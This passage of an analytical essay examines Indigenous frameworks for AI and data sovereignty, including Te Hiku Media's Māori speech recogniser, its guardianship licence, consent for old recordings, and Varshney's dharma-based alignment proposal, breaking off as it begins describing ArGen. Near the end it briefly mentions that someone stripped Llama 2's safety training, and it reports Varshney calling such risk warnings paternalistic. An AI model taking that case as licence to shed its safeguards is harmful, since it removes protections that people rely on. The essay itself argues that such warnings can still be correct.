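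| Relationality and reciprocity | Encode how humans and non-humans depend on each other, and let the community decide AI's place among them | Ask whether speakers' ties to kin and places belong in the database before designing it |
| Responsibility, relevance and accountability | Answer to the community first | Fix a fault that a village teacher reported before adding a feature for an outside customer |
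| Governance from Indigenous protocols | Base rules for the use, role and rights of AI on existing or adapted protocols | Find out who may hear which songs, and set access permissions to match |
| The cultural nature of computing | Notice their own cultural assumptions and make room for others | Question a form that allows only one author per story |
| Ethical design of the extended stack | Consider hardware and energy from extraction to disposal, and do no harm | Ask a supplier where its metals come from and whether it takes back old machines |
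| Data sovereignty | Let communities control how others collect, analyse and use their data | Cancel a training run when the consent filter fails |

In van de Poel's terms, most of these guidelines are norms. The working group offers them as a starting point from which communities can write their own, and warns that they do not replace a relationship with a particular community. It also declines to rank them, so designers have no rule for choosing when two conflict. For example, retraining a model after each lapse of consent respects data sovereignty, but the extra electricity counts against it under the guideline on the extended stack. "Do no harm" is hard to satisfy literally while computers contain mined metal, so a team would have to ask the community which harm it would rather accept. The position paper lists how to translate cultural values into code as an open question.

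### Protocols that belong to a place

Angie Abdilla, who had helped organise the first Hawaiʻi workshop, took up this question with a group of Aboriginal specialists. In *Out of the Black Box* (Abdilla, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021), they found the earlier work a good ethical starting point but not specific enough for programmers. They looked for the detail in protocols. "Look after Country" is too general to be a protocol, but a rule about where a young person directs their voice and gaze in front of a high-status Elder of the opposite gender could be one. Such rules vary from place to place, and the group doubts that a comprehensive list of Indigenous AI protocols is the right goal.

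Abdilla and colleagues also disagree with the idea of making kin with machines. They compare automated systems to toasters, which nobody calls unethical for burning toast, and say that agency lies in the worldview of the person who creates the algorithm. This makes it especially important who is present when someone writes the code.

Country Centred Design begins with the custodians of a place, whose authority guides the project. The team studies how Country and its people have dealt with similar problems, then settles on a strategy, and only then turns to technology. It leaves the form of the tool open and develops technical requirements only after successful tests with the community. An engineer who usually receives a requirements document in the first week would instead spend that week learning whose land the project is on and who needs to take part.

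In one case, the group turned a protocol into something close to programming logic. They imagined a man who treats his smart fridge as a brother. Traditional avoidance rules forbid him to exchange goods directly with his in-laws, so the group asked who would be accountable if the fridge gave his yoghurt to his mother-in-law. This led them to the idea of software that flags certain kinds of decision and waits for a qualified person to approve them. The idea keeps the structure of the avoidance rule, in which some exchanges cannot happen directly, but no longer involves in-laws. The group found it interesting but did not prototype it.

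One group tested a Murri marriage rule in genetic computing, where a program keeps a population of candidate algorithms, combines pairs of them to produce new ones, and repeats this over many generations. The population tends to lose diversity. Murri people, whose lands extend from western New South Wales to central Queensland, have a marriage system that maintains genetic health in small populations. The group wrote one member's version of this system as a rule for pairing algorithms. The rule determined which clans could pair and which clans their offspring would join.

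The group gave the tests to non-Indigenous programmers to see what would go wrong. The programmers left out death, and after a few generations of performing well on standard problems, the algorithms became too numerous. The programmers then kept only the "fittest" and limited how many females could mate, and several clans died out. The programmers refilled these clans with randomly generated algorithms, and the system ended up performing exactly like random selection.

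In its second attempt, the group gave each clan its own territory on a graph and had algorithms expire after three generations. A stable population now depended on birth rates. But knowledge about births is women's business, and the only team member briefing the programmers was a man, so the experiment failed again.

Abdilla and colleagues conclude that Indigenous knowledge has very little use when removed entirely from its context. The trial is weak evidence for such a general claim. They expected the first attempt to fail and did not run the same test with Indigenous programmers, so the culling alone might explain the result. The trial is better evidence of how specifications fail, because the programmers had the marriage rule but filled the gaps around it with their own habits.

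The group's remedy is to keep "blackfellas in the loop", which means involving the right Indigenous person, with the right authority, in the right context. An engineer who noticed that nobody had said when an algorithm should die would ask that person instead of choosing a default.

### A cannon and its guardians

Shedlock and Hudson's 2022 model is for making IT artefacts, which can be anything from an app to a digital copy of an object. They call it a kaupapa Māori model, meaning it starts from Māori principles and ways of working. Chung and colleagues explain its three parts. Framing means working out what the artefact is for, with attention to the tribe's language. Relationships make the builders accountable for choices such as which data to collect and how to present them. Engagement includes asking permission before building anything, through the tribe's procedures and often with a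 ceremony.

Chung and colleagues used the model to make a 3D copy of a carronade, a short cannon, at Te Ruapekapeka in New Zealand, where Māori warriors fought British forces and their allies in 1846. Their first version was a rough guess, which they used to start a conversation with the tribal community. They learned that guardianship of the cannon had to extend to its digital copy, and they set out to identify the guardians and establish who would approve each stage. On later visits they photographed the real cannon and reproduced its broken muzzle and cracks. One person in a tribal focus group wanted to imagine it firing at the British lines, so the team made phone and virtual reality versions for that purpose.

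An engineer following this model would show people something unfinished early. The engineer would need a named guardian's approval before adding a story about the battle to the app, which is much easier to check than "respect for a tribal treasure".

The case does not show that the model works better than ordinary design. Chung and colleagues report no comparison, and Shedlock co-wrote both the model and the case study. The cannon involved no AI, although Munn considers the model suitable for AI applications. Munn says accountability lasts for the life of the project, while Chung and colleagues place it mainly in the early stages. This difference would matter for the speech model, because the difficulty with consent arises in year three. Shedlock's later framework, TAIHONOHONO, covers more of what happens after construction. According to Victoria University of Wellington, knowledge from the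 finished artefact feeds back into the tribe's existing knowledge.

### Ubuntu at each stage of development

Ubuntu is an African philosophy whose name means roughly "humanness" in the Nguni languages of southern Africa. On this view, people become persons through their relationships with others, and acting well means caring for one another and helping the community flourish over time. Individuals also have dignity that does not depend on their ability to reason.

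Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, use Ubuntu to describe trust in AI as a relationship. In their account, both sides accept obligations and some vulnerability, and they have to repair the relationship when something goes wrong. Regulators and companies often treat trustworthiness instead as a property of a system that an auditor can certify.

Amugongo and colleagues propose four principles. Communitarianism means designing for the good of the whole community and involving it in the main decisions. Respect for others includes consent by the group as well as by each person. Integrity means doing what is right even when the law does not require it. Design publicity means being open from the start about a system's goals and the reasons for its design. Because they doubt that another separate framework would have much effect, they fit these principles into agile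 development, in which teams build software in short, repeated cycles.

One example is a system that advises doctors on antibiotics. At the requirements stage, patients, clinicians and pharmacists help define the problem. During data collection, they help decide which records the team needs, and patients can limit the reuse of their data without penalty. At the design stage, they judge whether the system's explanations make sense. For the evaluation, they agree on what success means, perhaps fewer inappropriate prescriptions without longer delays in treatment. After release, the team publishes failure rates and restores the last stable version if an update makes the advice worse.

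An engineer evaluating the system would use criteria that the clinic had helped to write, in addition to any standard benchmark. If the system's bad advice harmed a patient, the team would have to acknowledge the failure and try to repair the damage, as well as fix the code.

Many designers with no interest in Ubuntu would make similar recommendations, and Amugongo and colleagues accept that their principles may overlap with existing ones. Ubuntu makes a clearer difference in their second example, an AI tutor. They reject the goal of replacing teachers because they see education as something people do together. This rules out a tutor designed to replace teachers, however accurate, before anyone has written requirements for it.

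Some critics find Ubuntu too ambiguous to be practical. Amugongo and colleagues respond with concrete steps, but they have not tried them on a real system and offer no way to measure trust. A team could check that a workshop took place without knowing whether anyone trusted the developers more afterwards, which is much the same difficulty as with relationality. Amugongo and colleagues also do not say what should happen when a patient wants to contribute records and the community refuses.

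They propose that a committee representing everyone with a stake in the system review it periodically after release. For the speech model, such a committee could meet before training and decide what to do with the model if some consents lapse. The developer would then know in year two whether to build a removable module.

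## Can a community's authority be built into data, licences and infrastructure?

A developer can respect a community's decision about a song without understanding the song. The developer needs to know who has authority over the recording, what they have allowed and how to ask them about new uses. Several tools record this information or help to enforce it, and all of them leave the interpretation of a tradition to the people who hold it, so nobody has to write a specification for relationality. But the tools only work if developers ask and communities can enforce a refusal.

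### Principles and labels

The CARE principles are the most general of these tools. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, released them in 2019 as a counterpart to the FAIR principles, which ask researchers to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A genetic database could meet all four FAIR criteria without giving any say to the people whose genes it describes. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, Indigenous peoples should benefit from the data and govern it. Those who work with the data should be able to show how they support the people's self-determination, and should put the people's rights and wellbeing first at every stage, including in unplanned later uses.

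OpenCanada's *Canada Wants Sovereign AI. But Sovereign for Whom?* explains the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession, which First Nations in Canada use. Suppose a university records elders for a language project. Ownership means that the information belongs to the First Nation collectively. Control gives the Nation authority over the project, from planning to the use of the results. Access means that the Nation can get to the recordings wherever the university keeps them, and can decide who else may. Possession means physical control, which matters because a Nation whose recordings are on someone else's server has to rely on the server's owner to respect the other three principles.

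OCAP is a First Nations framework, and Inuit and Métis have their own laws and approaches to data. Individual First Nations apply OCAP differently. One might run its own servers, while another negotiates an agreement with a commercial cloud company. A developer who has followed OCAP with one Nation still has to ask the next one what it wants.

Traditional Knowledge (TK) labels are digital tags that communities add to items in public collections to show where they came from and how others should use them (Kukutai, 2024, *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*). The Passamaquoddy, a people of north-eastern North America, have labelled 1890 wax-cylinder recordings of their people. The Library of Congress still holds the recordings, but anyone who looks them up can now find the Passamaquoddy's conditions for using them. Māori and American researchers later designed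 ten Biocultural (BC) labels for research data about living things. One shows that a community has set conditions for consent, and another that it is open to commercial use. Three Māori tribes have put BC labels on a national database of plants, fungi and microbes.

Labels work only when people read them and choose to follow them. A program that gathers training data from the web may copy a sound file without the catalogue page that carries its label, and a developer who sees the label can ignore it. Labels are most useful to an honest archivist or researcher who would otherwise not know whom to ask.

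### Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media began in 1990 as a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand. Five iwi (tribes) own it collectively, according to RNZ, the country's public radio broadcaster. In 2013 it asked local elders what to do with its archive, and they agreed that the recordings should go online for the community. Te Hiku built its own platform because the big global platforms' terms of use would have required it to sign over certain rights. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* tells this history and puts the archive's native speech at about 1,000 hours.

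Transcribing so much speech by hand was slow, so in 2016 Te Hiku turned to automatic speech recognition. A recogniser learns from labelled speech, meaning recordings paired with the exact words spoken. Te Hiku first invited elders to the station to read phrases aloud, but it needed far more speech than they could provide. In 2018 it ran a public campaign called Kōrero Māori. In ten days more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of labelled speech.

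Te Hiku trained its first model on nearly 400 hours of labelled speech. It later trained a bilingual model from scratch because Māori speakers often switch between Māori and English. By 2024 the training data had grown to about 5,000 hours. Over the same period the word error rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent, as Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*. This rate is the number of words the model gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript, so 10 per cent means one error for every ten words spoken.

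Te Hiku does not release a model just because its error rate has fallen. The language specialists refused to release one new version with a better score because it could not spell what their own elders said. Many northern speakers pronounce "wh" as "h" but spell it in the usual way, so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier models handled this correctly, but the new one sometimes wrote *whakamua* (forward) as "haka mua", which makes no sense. It also confused two common grammatical words, *ko* and *kua*, but the specialists were willing to release a model with that fault because either word still gave a grammatical sentence.

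The engineers suspected that the cause was the 930 hours of English they had recently added to the training data, because an "h" sound in English nearly always means the letter "h". They added about 90 hours of Māori from different regions and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that switched between the two languages. This fixed the problem and lowered the error rate further. An outside company could have made the same repair, but only if it had noticed the fault and cared about it more than about the better score.

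### How good is it now?

Te Hiku's model is small, with 120 million parameters, while the large versions of Whisper, OpenAI's general speech model, have 1,550 million. *Te Hiku Media CEO Peter-Lucas Jones on Time Magazine's TIME100 AI list* (Dinsdale, 2024) reports that *Time* nevertheless judged in 2024 that the model outperformed similar attempts by major international technology companies. *Time* put its accuracy at 92 per cent for Māori, and NVIDIA puts it at 82 per cent for speech that mixes Māori and English. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) still gave both figures in May 2026.

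General models have improved since then, but it is hard to say by how much in Māori. ElevenLabs' *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription* advertises an error rate of 3.1 per cent, compared with Te Hiku's 10, but the figures are not directly comparable because ElevenLabs used a public test called FLEURS and Te Hiku uses its own, Te Taumata.

Duncan, Leoni and colleagues at Te Hiku explain in *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (2024) why they distrust the speech benchmark FLEURS. Its Māori sentences are translations from Wikipedia. These sentences mention Māori people only four times, always in connection with arriving in New Zealand some 800 years ago. The translator described heavy traffic with a word for physical or emotional weight. FLEURS appears to have only four Māori speakers, two of whom pronounce the language poorly. Te Hiku's own benchmark, Te Taumata, has 37 speakers in interviews,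 conversations and meetings, and gives priority to people born before 1930, who learned Māori in homes with little English. As Te Hiku's model got better at understanding these older speakers, it got worse on FLEURS.

Te Hiku keeps Te Taumata private to protect the community's sovereignty, although it works with others developing Māori speech recognition. Companies therefore cannot train their models on the test, but ElevenLabs also cannot use it to show that its model is now better. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with overall scores. It tested Whisper on interviews in English, Cantonese, Taishanese and Māori, and the best version had an error rate of 12.1 per cent. Yet some versions did poorly at detecting and transcribing the non-English passages, which would matter most to a community archive.

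### A licence based on guardianship

Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence treats the holder of data as a guardian instead of an owner. Contributors keep ownership of their recordings, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, and Te Hiku may use the data only for the benefit of Māori. ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, explains that outside partners also work under the licence.

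Other organisations can use Te Hiku's speech tools through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends a recording to Te Hiku's system and gets a result back, but never receives a copy of the model. They must first sign a legally binding agreement which, according to Kukutai, bans them from using the tools for surveillance or tracking, building collections of Māori language data, mining Māori data, or doing anything else that is inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty. The last ban could cover harms that nobody foresaw when the licence was written, but a court might struggle to apply it because even people who work on data sovereignty disagree about what the term means. The API also gives Te Hiku a quicker remedy, because the operator of an API can cut off a customer without going to court.

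When Lionbridge, an American company that collected speech data for technology firms, offered to pay for recordings of spoken Māori, Te Hiku refused and spoke out against the offer. The Māori data specialist Karaitiana Taiuru pointed out a conflict of interest, since Te Hiku was building Māori language tools itself. Taiuru praised Te Hiku's work but thought both organisations were helping to make the language a normal part of life. Māori is an official language of New Zealand, and its advocates had fought for people to share it.

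Te Hiku does have a conflict of interest, but that doesn't show it was wrong to refuse. If Lionbridge had bought the recordings, its clients could have sold products made from them to Māori speakers, who would have had no say in how the products worked. Te Hiku answers to five iwi, who can object if it misuses its position. Taiuru's other point is harder to answer. A language revives when many people use it, including in products that no guardian has approved, and a strict licence could slow that revival.

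These tools differ greatly in what a court would enforce:

| Tool | What it does | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| CARE principles | Guide an organisation's policy on data | None by themselves |
| OCAP principles | Set out a First Nation's authority over its information | None by themselves, but a contract or a Nation's own law can make them binding |
| TK and BC labels | Show a community's conditions next to an item | None by themselves |
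| Kaitiakitanga licence with a signed agreement | Limits what users may do with data and tools | Binds those who have agreed to it |
| Encryption and local servers | Prevent outsiders from reading the data | None, but they work without a court |

A contract binds only its parties. If a customer of Te Hiku passed transcripts to another company, Te Hiku could sue the customer, but the contract wouldn't bind the other company. Te Hiku would also have to find out about the transfer, which would be difficult because the operator of an API can count the recordings a customer sends but can't easily see what happens to the transcripts.

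New Zealand's general law does little to fill this gap. Kukutai notes that the country has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. In August 2026 the country's Human Rights Commission said that Māori data sovereignty must be central to how people develop and govern AI. The commission's report, covered in the Otago Daily Times' *Commission calls for human rights-centred, Te Tiriti focus to AI*, makes recommendations to the government but does not change the law.

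### Consent for a new purpose

People who agree to a recording have not necessarily agreed to let a machine learn from it. OpenCanada cites a community health study, an oral history in an archive and the information that citizens provide to get public services. Many people agreed before the technology existed, so they could not have considered it.

The problem also affects Te Hiku, whose models learn only from material contributed with full consent, according to The Spinoff. Consent is straightforward for the Kōrero Māori campaign, because the volunteers knew they were helping to build a speech recogniser. But the archive contains the voices of people born in the late nineteenth century, who agreed to speak on the radio but must have died before Te Hiku began its AI work in 2016. Any consent to train on their voices must have come from others on their behalf, such as their families or the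 elders who advised the station. Many Māori would accept this because they see such knowledge as collective, though a European privacy lawyer might not. A community licence can therefore settle who decides for the dead, which a form signed by each speaker can't do.

Some organisations don't ask because they believe they hold no Māori data. Taiuru told Te Ao Māori News, a Māori news service, that agencies and companies have denied holding any because they had never labelled it as Māori. Taiuru gave the example of an organisation that denies holding Māori data although 15 per cent of its DNA samples might come from Māori.

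In November 2026, at New Zealand's first Indigenous Tech Summit, Taiuru presented a specification meant to prevent this. Te Ao Māori News' *New Māori data sovereignty framework aims to protect data in AI systems* (2026) describes 80 verifiable requirements that developers must meet, covering every stage of an AI system's life. The specification sorts data into three classes. Developers may use noa data, which is free of restriction. They must consult the guardians before using tapu (sacred or restricted) data. Rāhui data must stay offline, and the relevant Māori authority decides how to manage it.

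An engineer could quickly build this into a filter, since it needs only one label per item and three rules. Deciding on the labels would take longer, because two families may classify the same genealogy differently. The specification also allows Māori to withdraw their data if a system proves racist or biased. But as with the consent that expires after three years, withdrawing the files would not remove what a model had already learned from them. Taiuru's specification is at an early stage, and developers have yet to show how it works in practice.

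### Keeping the system at home

A community that physically controls its data infrastructure depends less on other people's promises. In May 2026 a Māori data trust, Te Kāhui Raraunga, introduced Te Pā Tūwatawata, a storage network for tribes, marae (communal meeting places) and other organisations. The network encrypts data in transit and in storage, and only the group that deposited the data holds the keys. Erena Mikaere, an adviser to the project, said that the sovereignty of a nation without its own digital infrastructure "stops at the server door" (Te Ao Māori News, *Māori-owned data storage network hailed as a significant step towards data sovereignty*, 2026).

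Encryption protects recordings only while nobody is using them. To train a model, a group has to decrypt its recordings, and if it does this on a rented machine abroad, it gives up much of what the network protected. Kukutai describes a stricter design by the Māori company Āhau. Families use its app to record their genealogy, and the information stays encrypted on their devices or on their kinship group's computer. The company has no central server, so it would have nothing to hand over if somebody bought it or took it to court.

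Some newer AI systems follow the same idea. In July 2026 Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, held a gathering where participants in its seven-week training programme for Indigenous people presented platforms they had built. *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that the participants intended the platforms to run locally, with nothing leaving the community's network. SAI Cheese, an app for preventing dental problems, stores health data locally. Portage supports schoolteachers with a model trained on cultural knowledge, and starts with a data governance step. Landlens analyses the cumulative effects of land developments. Because it uses public data, keeping a community's questions private matters more than keeping the data private.

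Local systems are feasible because running a trained model takes far less computing than training it, and a small model fits on an ordinary computer. A community might have to accept a weaker model, and somebody has to maintain the machine. People pitched these systems at the end of a short course, so the pitches show what the designers wanted more than what communities will use.

Besides keeping outsiders away, a community has to decide who inside it may see what. A dental record, for example, shouldn't be open to the whole village. Animikii, an Indigenous technology company in British Columbia, deals with this in a platform called Niiwin. In BetaKit's *Q&A*, Animikii's founder, Jeff Ward, explains that communities design their own database structure, so they don't have to fit their information into categories somebody else chose. They then decide which roles in an organisation can see which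 data.

### What "closed" can mean

A project in Hawaiʻi used a looser kind of closed system. Hawaiian immersion schools have their own official tests, written only in Hawaiian. Most of the statisticians who check whether the questions work don't know Hawaiian, and the question writers aren't statisticians. Translating the questions for the statisticians would break confidentiality rules, so the programme had relied on a few people who understood both Hawaiian and statistics.

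*Bridging Psychometric and Content Development Practices with AI* (Kūkea-Shultz and Brockmann, 2025) describes how the programme tried AI on 58 questions that had produced odd results, such as hardly distinguishing strong pupils from weak ones. The team loaded the questions, their statistics and the programme's manuals into Google's NotebookLM, a tool that answers from documents its users supply. NotebookLM compared each question with three to five good ones and suggested what was wrong, such as ambiguous wording or too many steps. Its English paraphrases were temporary, and the Hawaiian text remained the authoritative version. After people had checked this analysis, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote it in plain language for the question writers. A member of the Hawaiian team had to approve the result before any writer saw it.

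Kūkea-Shultz and Brockmann call this a closed environment and connect it with the CARE principles, but the data went to a Google service. To protect it, the programme relied on a business account, the deletion of each session's history and an assurance that nobody would train a model on the material. Claude never had direct access to the secure questions, but Anthropic could keep the Claude sessions for 30 days. In First Nations' terms, the programme kept control of the data but not possession.

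This may still have been a sensible choice. The questions lose most of their value once pupils have taken the test, and the programme had few people who could do the work by hand. The same choice would be harder to justify for recordings of a ceremony, because a leak would do harm for much longer. A community that reads "closed" in a proposal should ask whether the system technically prevents data from leaving or a contract forbids it.

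### Guardians with and without a budget

At the University of Waikato, Te Taka Keegan and master's student Kingsley Eng made an artificial voice that speaks the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect of Māori. They used about 2,200 sentences read by one respected language expert. In February, Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led 'sovereign AI'* (2026) reported that people close to the speaker struggled to tell the artificial voice from the real one, and that a public release was expected soon. By May, Telkom University's page reported that Keegan was discussing guardianship of the voice with the speaker's three iwi instead of releasing it publicly.

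The case for guardianship is unusually strong when a model reproduces a single recognisable voice, since anyone with the model could make the speaker say anything. But guardianship also costs money. An unrestricted award from Google helped pay for the project's development, and a Wellington company donated a year of web hosting and computing. The three iwi would be taking on a system that somebody has to pay to run after that year. Te Hiku will face a similar funding question on a larger scale. A government research fund has supported its language programme, Papa Reo, since 2020, but the seven-year grant is nearly over.

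In 2026 Google also worked directly with a Māori guardian to give Google Maps a new voice, which pronounces the Māori names of towns and cities better. Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the national Māori Language Commission, is the first guardian of the word list, with a wider group planned for later, according to *Te reo Māori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026). Many more people will hear this voice than will ever use a tribal one. But the commission looks after the word list while Google runs the model and the map, and the voice has one general New Zealand accent.

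The choice of accent matters because authority over a language can move from a foreign company to a national body without reaching the people who speak a dialect. In *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2026) warn that national "sovereign AI" projects may challenge the dominance of English while creating a new ranking among a country's own languages and varieties. This concern also applies to Te Hiku, since Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours the Māori spoken in the far north. Keegan hopes that other iwi will use the Waikato voice as a template for their own dialects, which would spread authority more widely but divide an already small supply of speakers and money.

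### Sharing between communities

In a data commons, several parties share data under rules they set together. UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre, discussed the idea with Indigenous leaders and others in New York on 22 September 2026, and UNESCO published the conclusions a month later. According to the summary in AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), communities would set the conditions for access to their linguistic and cultural data and take part in decisions from the earliest stages of design. The GovLab is running a six-month programme of online training and mentoring for five or six Indigenous-led projects.

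A commons could help with the shortage of data. If four communities that speak related dialects each had 100 hours of recordings, together they would have as much speech as Te Hiku used for its first model. They could also share the cost of a server, and a company would have to negotiate with all four instead of starting with whichever one most needed money.

Communities that pool their recordings would also have to agree on what uses to allow. If one community permits commercial use and another forbids it, a model trained on all the recordings would have to stay non-commercial. In general, the strictest conditions would apply to everyone, and if one community withdrew, the others would have to retrain the model. A commons might therefore work better for tools and expertise than for recordings, at least until its members trust one another.

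UNESCO's conclusions aren't binding. AIthropology Lab also points out that Microsoft helped to convene the meeting, although communities are supposed to set the terms on which companies use their data. But participants could not have persuaded a company to change its terms if no companies had taken part.

### Data that outsiders already have

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reported that 1,381 of those hours were in Māori. This was only 0.2 per cent of the total but roughly four times what volunteers had recorded in Te Hiku's campaign. Te Hiku's Papa Reo project responded with a post called "OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation". Its main questions, which Willison (2023) quotes in *8th February 2023*, were where the Indigenous data came from and who gave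 OpenAI the right to make something from it and release the result.

In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, a user called mmitchell proposed working with Māori to clarify how others could use their data, then retraining Whisper without that data and re-releasing the model. Another user replied that the request was on the page of an English-only version. Even for the right version, the proposal would have been expensive to carry out, and it would not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

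A community could withdraw its recordings more easily if everything learned from them were held in a removable module, such as an adapter. One existing technique for this is LoRA, which adjusts only a small number of parameters. The University of Waikato's *Maori LLM report* describes it as a way of working with Māori when computing is scarce. But a module has to run on top of a general model. If that model is Whisper, deleting the module would not remove what Whisper learned from the 1,381 hours of recordings already used to train it. Modules can therefore protect only recordings that a community hands over from now on, and only if the developer doesn't give the module away.

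An API protects more, because the model never leaves the guardian's machine. Te Hiku can change it, restrict it or switch it off. But Te Hiku has to keep paying for a service that others could run themselves if it published the model, and people with a poor internet connection may be unable to use the service.

Some Māori think it is too late for much of this. One speaker in Te Ao Māori News' *Te Wiki o te Reo Maori* (2025) said that companies have "got our language already" and that a language is not a property right. The speaker wanted to balance sharing the language with respecting the experts who have spent their lives preserving it, and looked forward to virtual teachers of Māori.

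The speaker is right that no licence can take the language back. Te Hiku's licence covers only particular recordings and tools. Companies have mostly collected what was already on the web, whereas Te Hiku's most valuable recordings are of elders whose way of speaking is rare there. The technologist Amber Craig wants to go further and recover data that outsiders took. In Hill (2026), *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, Craig describes plans at Papawai Marae to bring back data about the community's land and water and host it on that land. The outsiders may well keep their copies, but the community would no longer have to ask them for the data.

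## Can an ethical tradition be trained into a language model?

Te Hiku's licence and Taiuru's three classes of data govern who may use a community's recordings, and leave interpretation of the recordings to the community. Others have tried to put a tradition's ethics into the model itself, so that it judges requests differently. Two attempts with reported measurements draw on Hindu and Buddhist thought.

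### Many small moral modules

Alignment means getting a model to behave according to a set of values. In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, Varshney (2024) argues that the companies doing this work treat one morality as correct for everybody. Customers cannot freely retrain a closed model, so a community cannot replace that morality with its own. The companies' principles also come from Western theories that look for universally right actions, outcomes or ideals of character. These principles are given as explicit instructions, although many peoples have taught right and wrong through stories, masks, sculpture or dance. Varshney questions even a seemingly uncontroversial rule such as "be harmless", asking to whom the model should be harmless.

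His alternative comes from Hindu thought. Dharma means right conduct and the values behind it. Part of it applies to everyone (*sādhāraṇa-dharma*), such as telling the truth and not harming living beings. Another part (*viśeṣa-dharma*) varies with a person's position, skills, relationships and circumstances. For example, a soldier can believe in non-harm and still kill enemy soldiers in battle, and a doctor can believe in truthfulness and still lie to a patient to spare them a shock. People learn such duties mainly from stories. Someone facing a dilemma between a father and a son looks for a similar one in the epics, and can extend the comparison to a teacher and a pupil. Varshney acknowledges critics who say that such accounts idealise Hinduism and pass over caste.

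An IBM computer scientist who grew up Hindu in the United States, he sets four requirements for alignment that doesn't impose one morality:

| Requirement | Proposed technique | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can tune the model to their users' values | Open models and a shared library of add-on modules | Access to closed models |
| Values come from communities and vary with context | A controller that picks modules for each request | A way to tell the controller whether it picked well |
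| Values can take forms other than commandments | Learning from stories, painting or dance | A method for drawing values out of metaphor |
| Communities can afford the technology | LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Training and support for the people who would use it |

A story from the *Mahābhārata* illustrates the last requirement. Ekalavya, a boy from a forest tribe, teaches himself archery in front of a statue of Droṇa, the royal instructor who had refused to teach him. When Droṇa finds out, he demands the boy's right thumb as a teacher's fee, and Ekalavya can no longer use what he has learned. A free model may likewise be useless to a community that can't pay for the computers needed to adapt it.

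LoRA, the technique already mentioned for making removable modules, makes fine-tuning cheaper. A language model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers. Suppose one grid has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 4.2 million numbers. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA leaves the grid unchanged and trains two thin grids, perhaps 2,048 by 8 and 8 by 2,048. Together these hold 32,768 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many as the original. Multiplied together, they produce a full-sized grid of corrections, which the software adds to the original numbers when the model runs. A community could train and publish its own corrections, and others could use, revise or ignore them.

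Varshney suggests using a contextual bandit as the controller. This algorithm picks an option for each situation, receives a reward and gradually learns which option earns the most reward in which situation. For example, a father might ask a clinic's chatbot about his adult son's diagnosis. One community's module might favour telling him, because illness is a family matter, and another's might favour keeping the son's secret. The controller would have to identify the two men as father and son. It would also have to determine whose duties apply if the father, the son and the clinic belong to different communities, and whoever set up the controller would in effect have decided that in advance.

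Choosing the controller's reward is also a problem. Varshney points out that existing tests cover common harms, such as hate speech, but miss harms specific to one context. He considers using karma, in which people earn merit for following their dharma and demerit for neglecting it, but accounts of karma don't usually explain how the scoring works.

Some of the parts exist. Jacaranda Health, which works in East Africa, had already trained the open model Llama 2 on 322 million tokens of Swahili and then on questions about health, farming and other local matters. For the technical side of his proposal, Varshney refers readers to *Alignment Studio*, a 2024 paper he wrote with colleagues on aligning models to "particular contextual regulations". Regulations vary with context, but they are still explicit instructions, so they don't help with the third requirement, which looks like the hardest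 of the four.

### Which duties should stay switched on?

If communities can retrain a model's morality, so can anyone else. Varshney himself cites a case in which someone removed Llama 2's safety training. He responds to warnings about danger by citing an argument that open models add negligible risk to what already exists, and by saying that dismantling such paternalistic warnings is part of decolonising AI. The first response concerned the models of 2023 and would need rechecking for much more capable ones. The second doesn't address the risk, because a paternalistic warning can still be correct.

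His distinction between common and particular duties suggests a better answer. The common duties could form a module that always stays on, while the controller switches among the particular ones. His diagram of the system includes both kinds. But a particular duty (*viśeṣa-dharma*) sometimes overrides a common one, as when the doctor lies, so the designers would still have to choose some principles for everybody, though far fewer, by deciding which common duties no context can override.

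Some critics of colonial AI do not object to universal principles. Varshney counts the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Anthropic drew on for its model's constitution, as an example of moral universalism. The Sydney group, by contrast, argued for Indigenous rights on the ground that they are human rights.

Current models may also be a poor starting point for learning duties that depend on relationships. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares how people and language models judge the same act in different circumstances. People's judgements shifted a great deal when, for example, someone broke a law for a parent instead of a stranger. Many models' judgements shifted less, or inconsistently. When a scenario contained an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger, changing the circumstances still affected people's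 judgements but hardly affected the models'. The paper suggests this is because training rewards models for following instructions.

This gives some support to Varshney's complaint about commandments. A tradition trained into a model as a list of orders may become more rigid. But copying people's favouritism towards their relatives wouldn't make a model follow *viśeṣa-dharma*, because such partiality is selfish under the Hindu ideal as he describes it.

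### A medical chatbot with a dharma score

In *ArGen*, Madan (2025) trained a very small open Llama model, with about a billion parameters, to act as MedGuide-AI, an assistant that gives general medical information. He used Google's Gemini to write roughly 6,000 training questions in the voice of ordinary patients. Some were medical, some were unrelated to medicine, and some began with a health worry and moved on to money or law.

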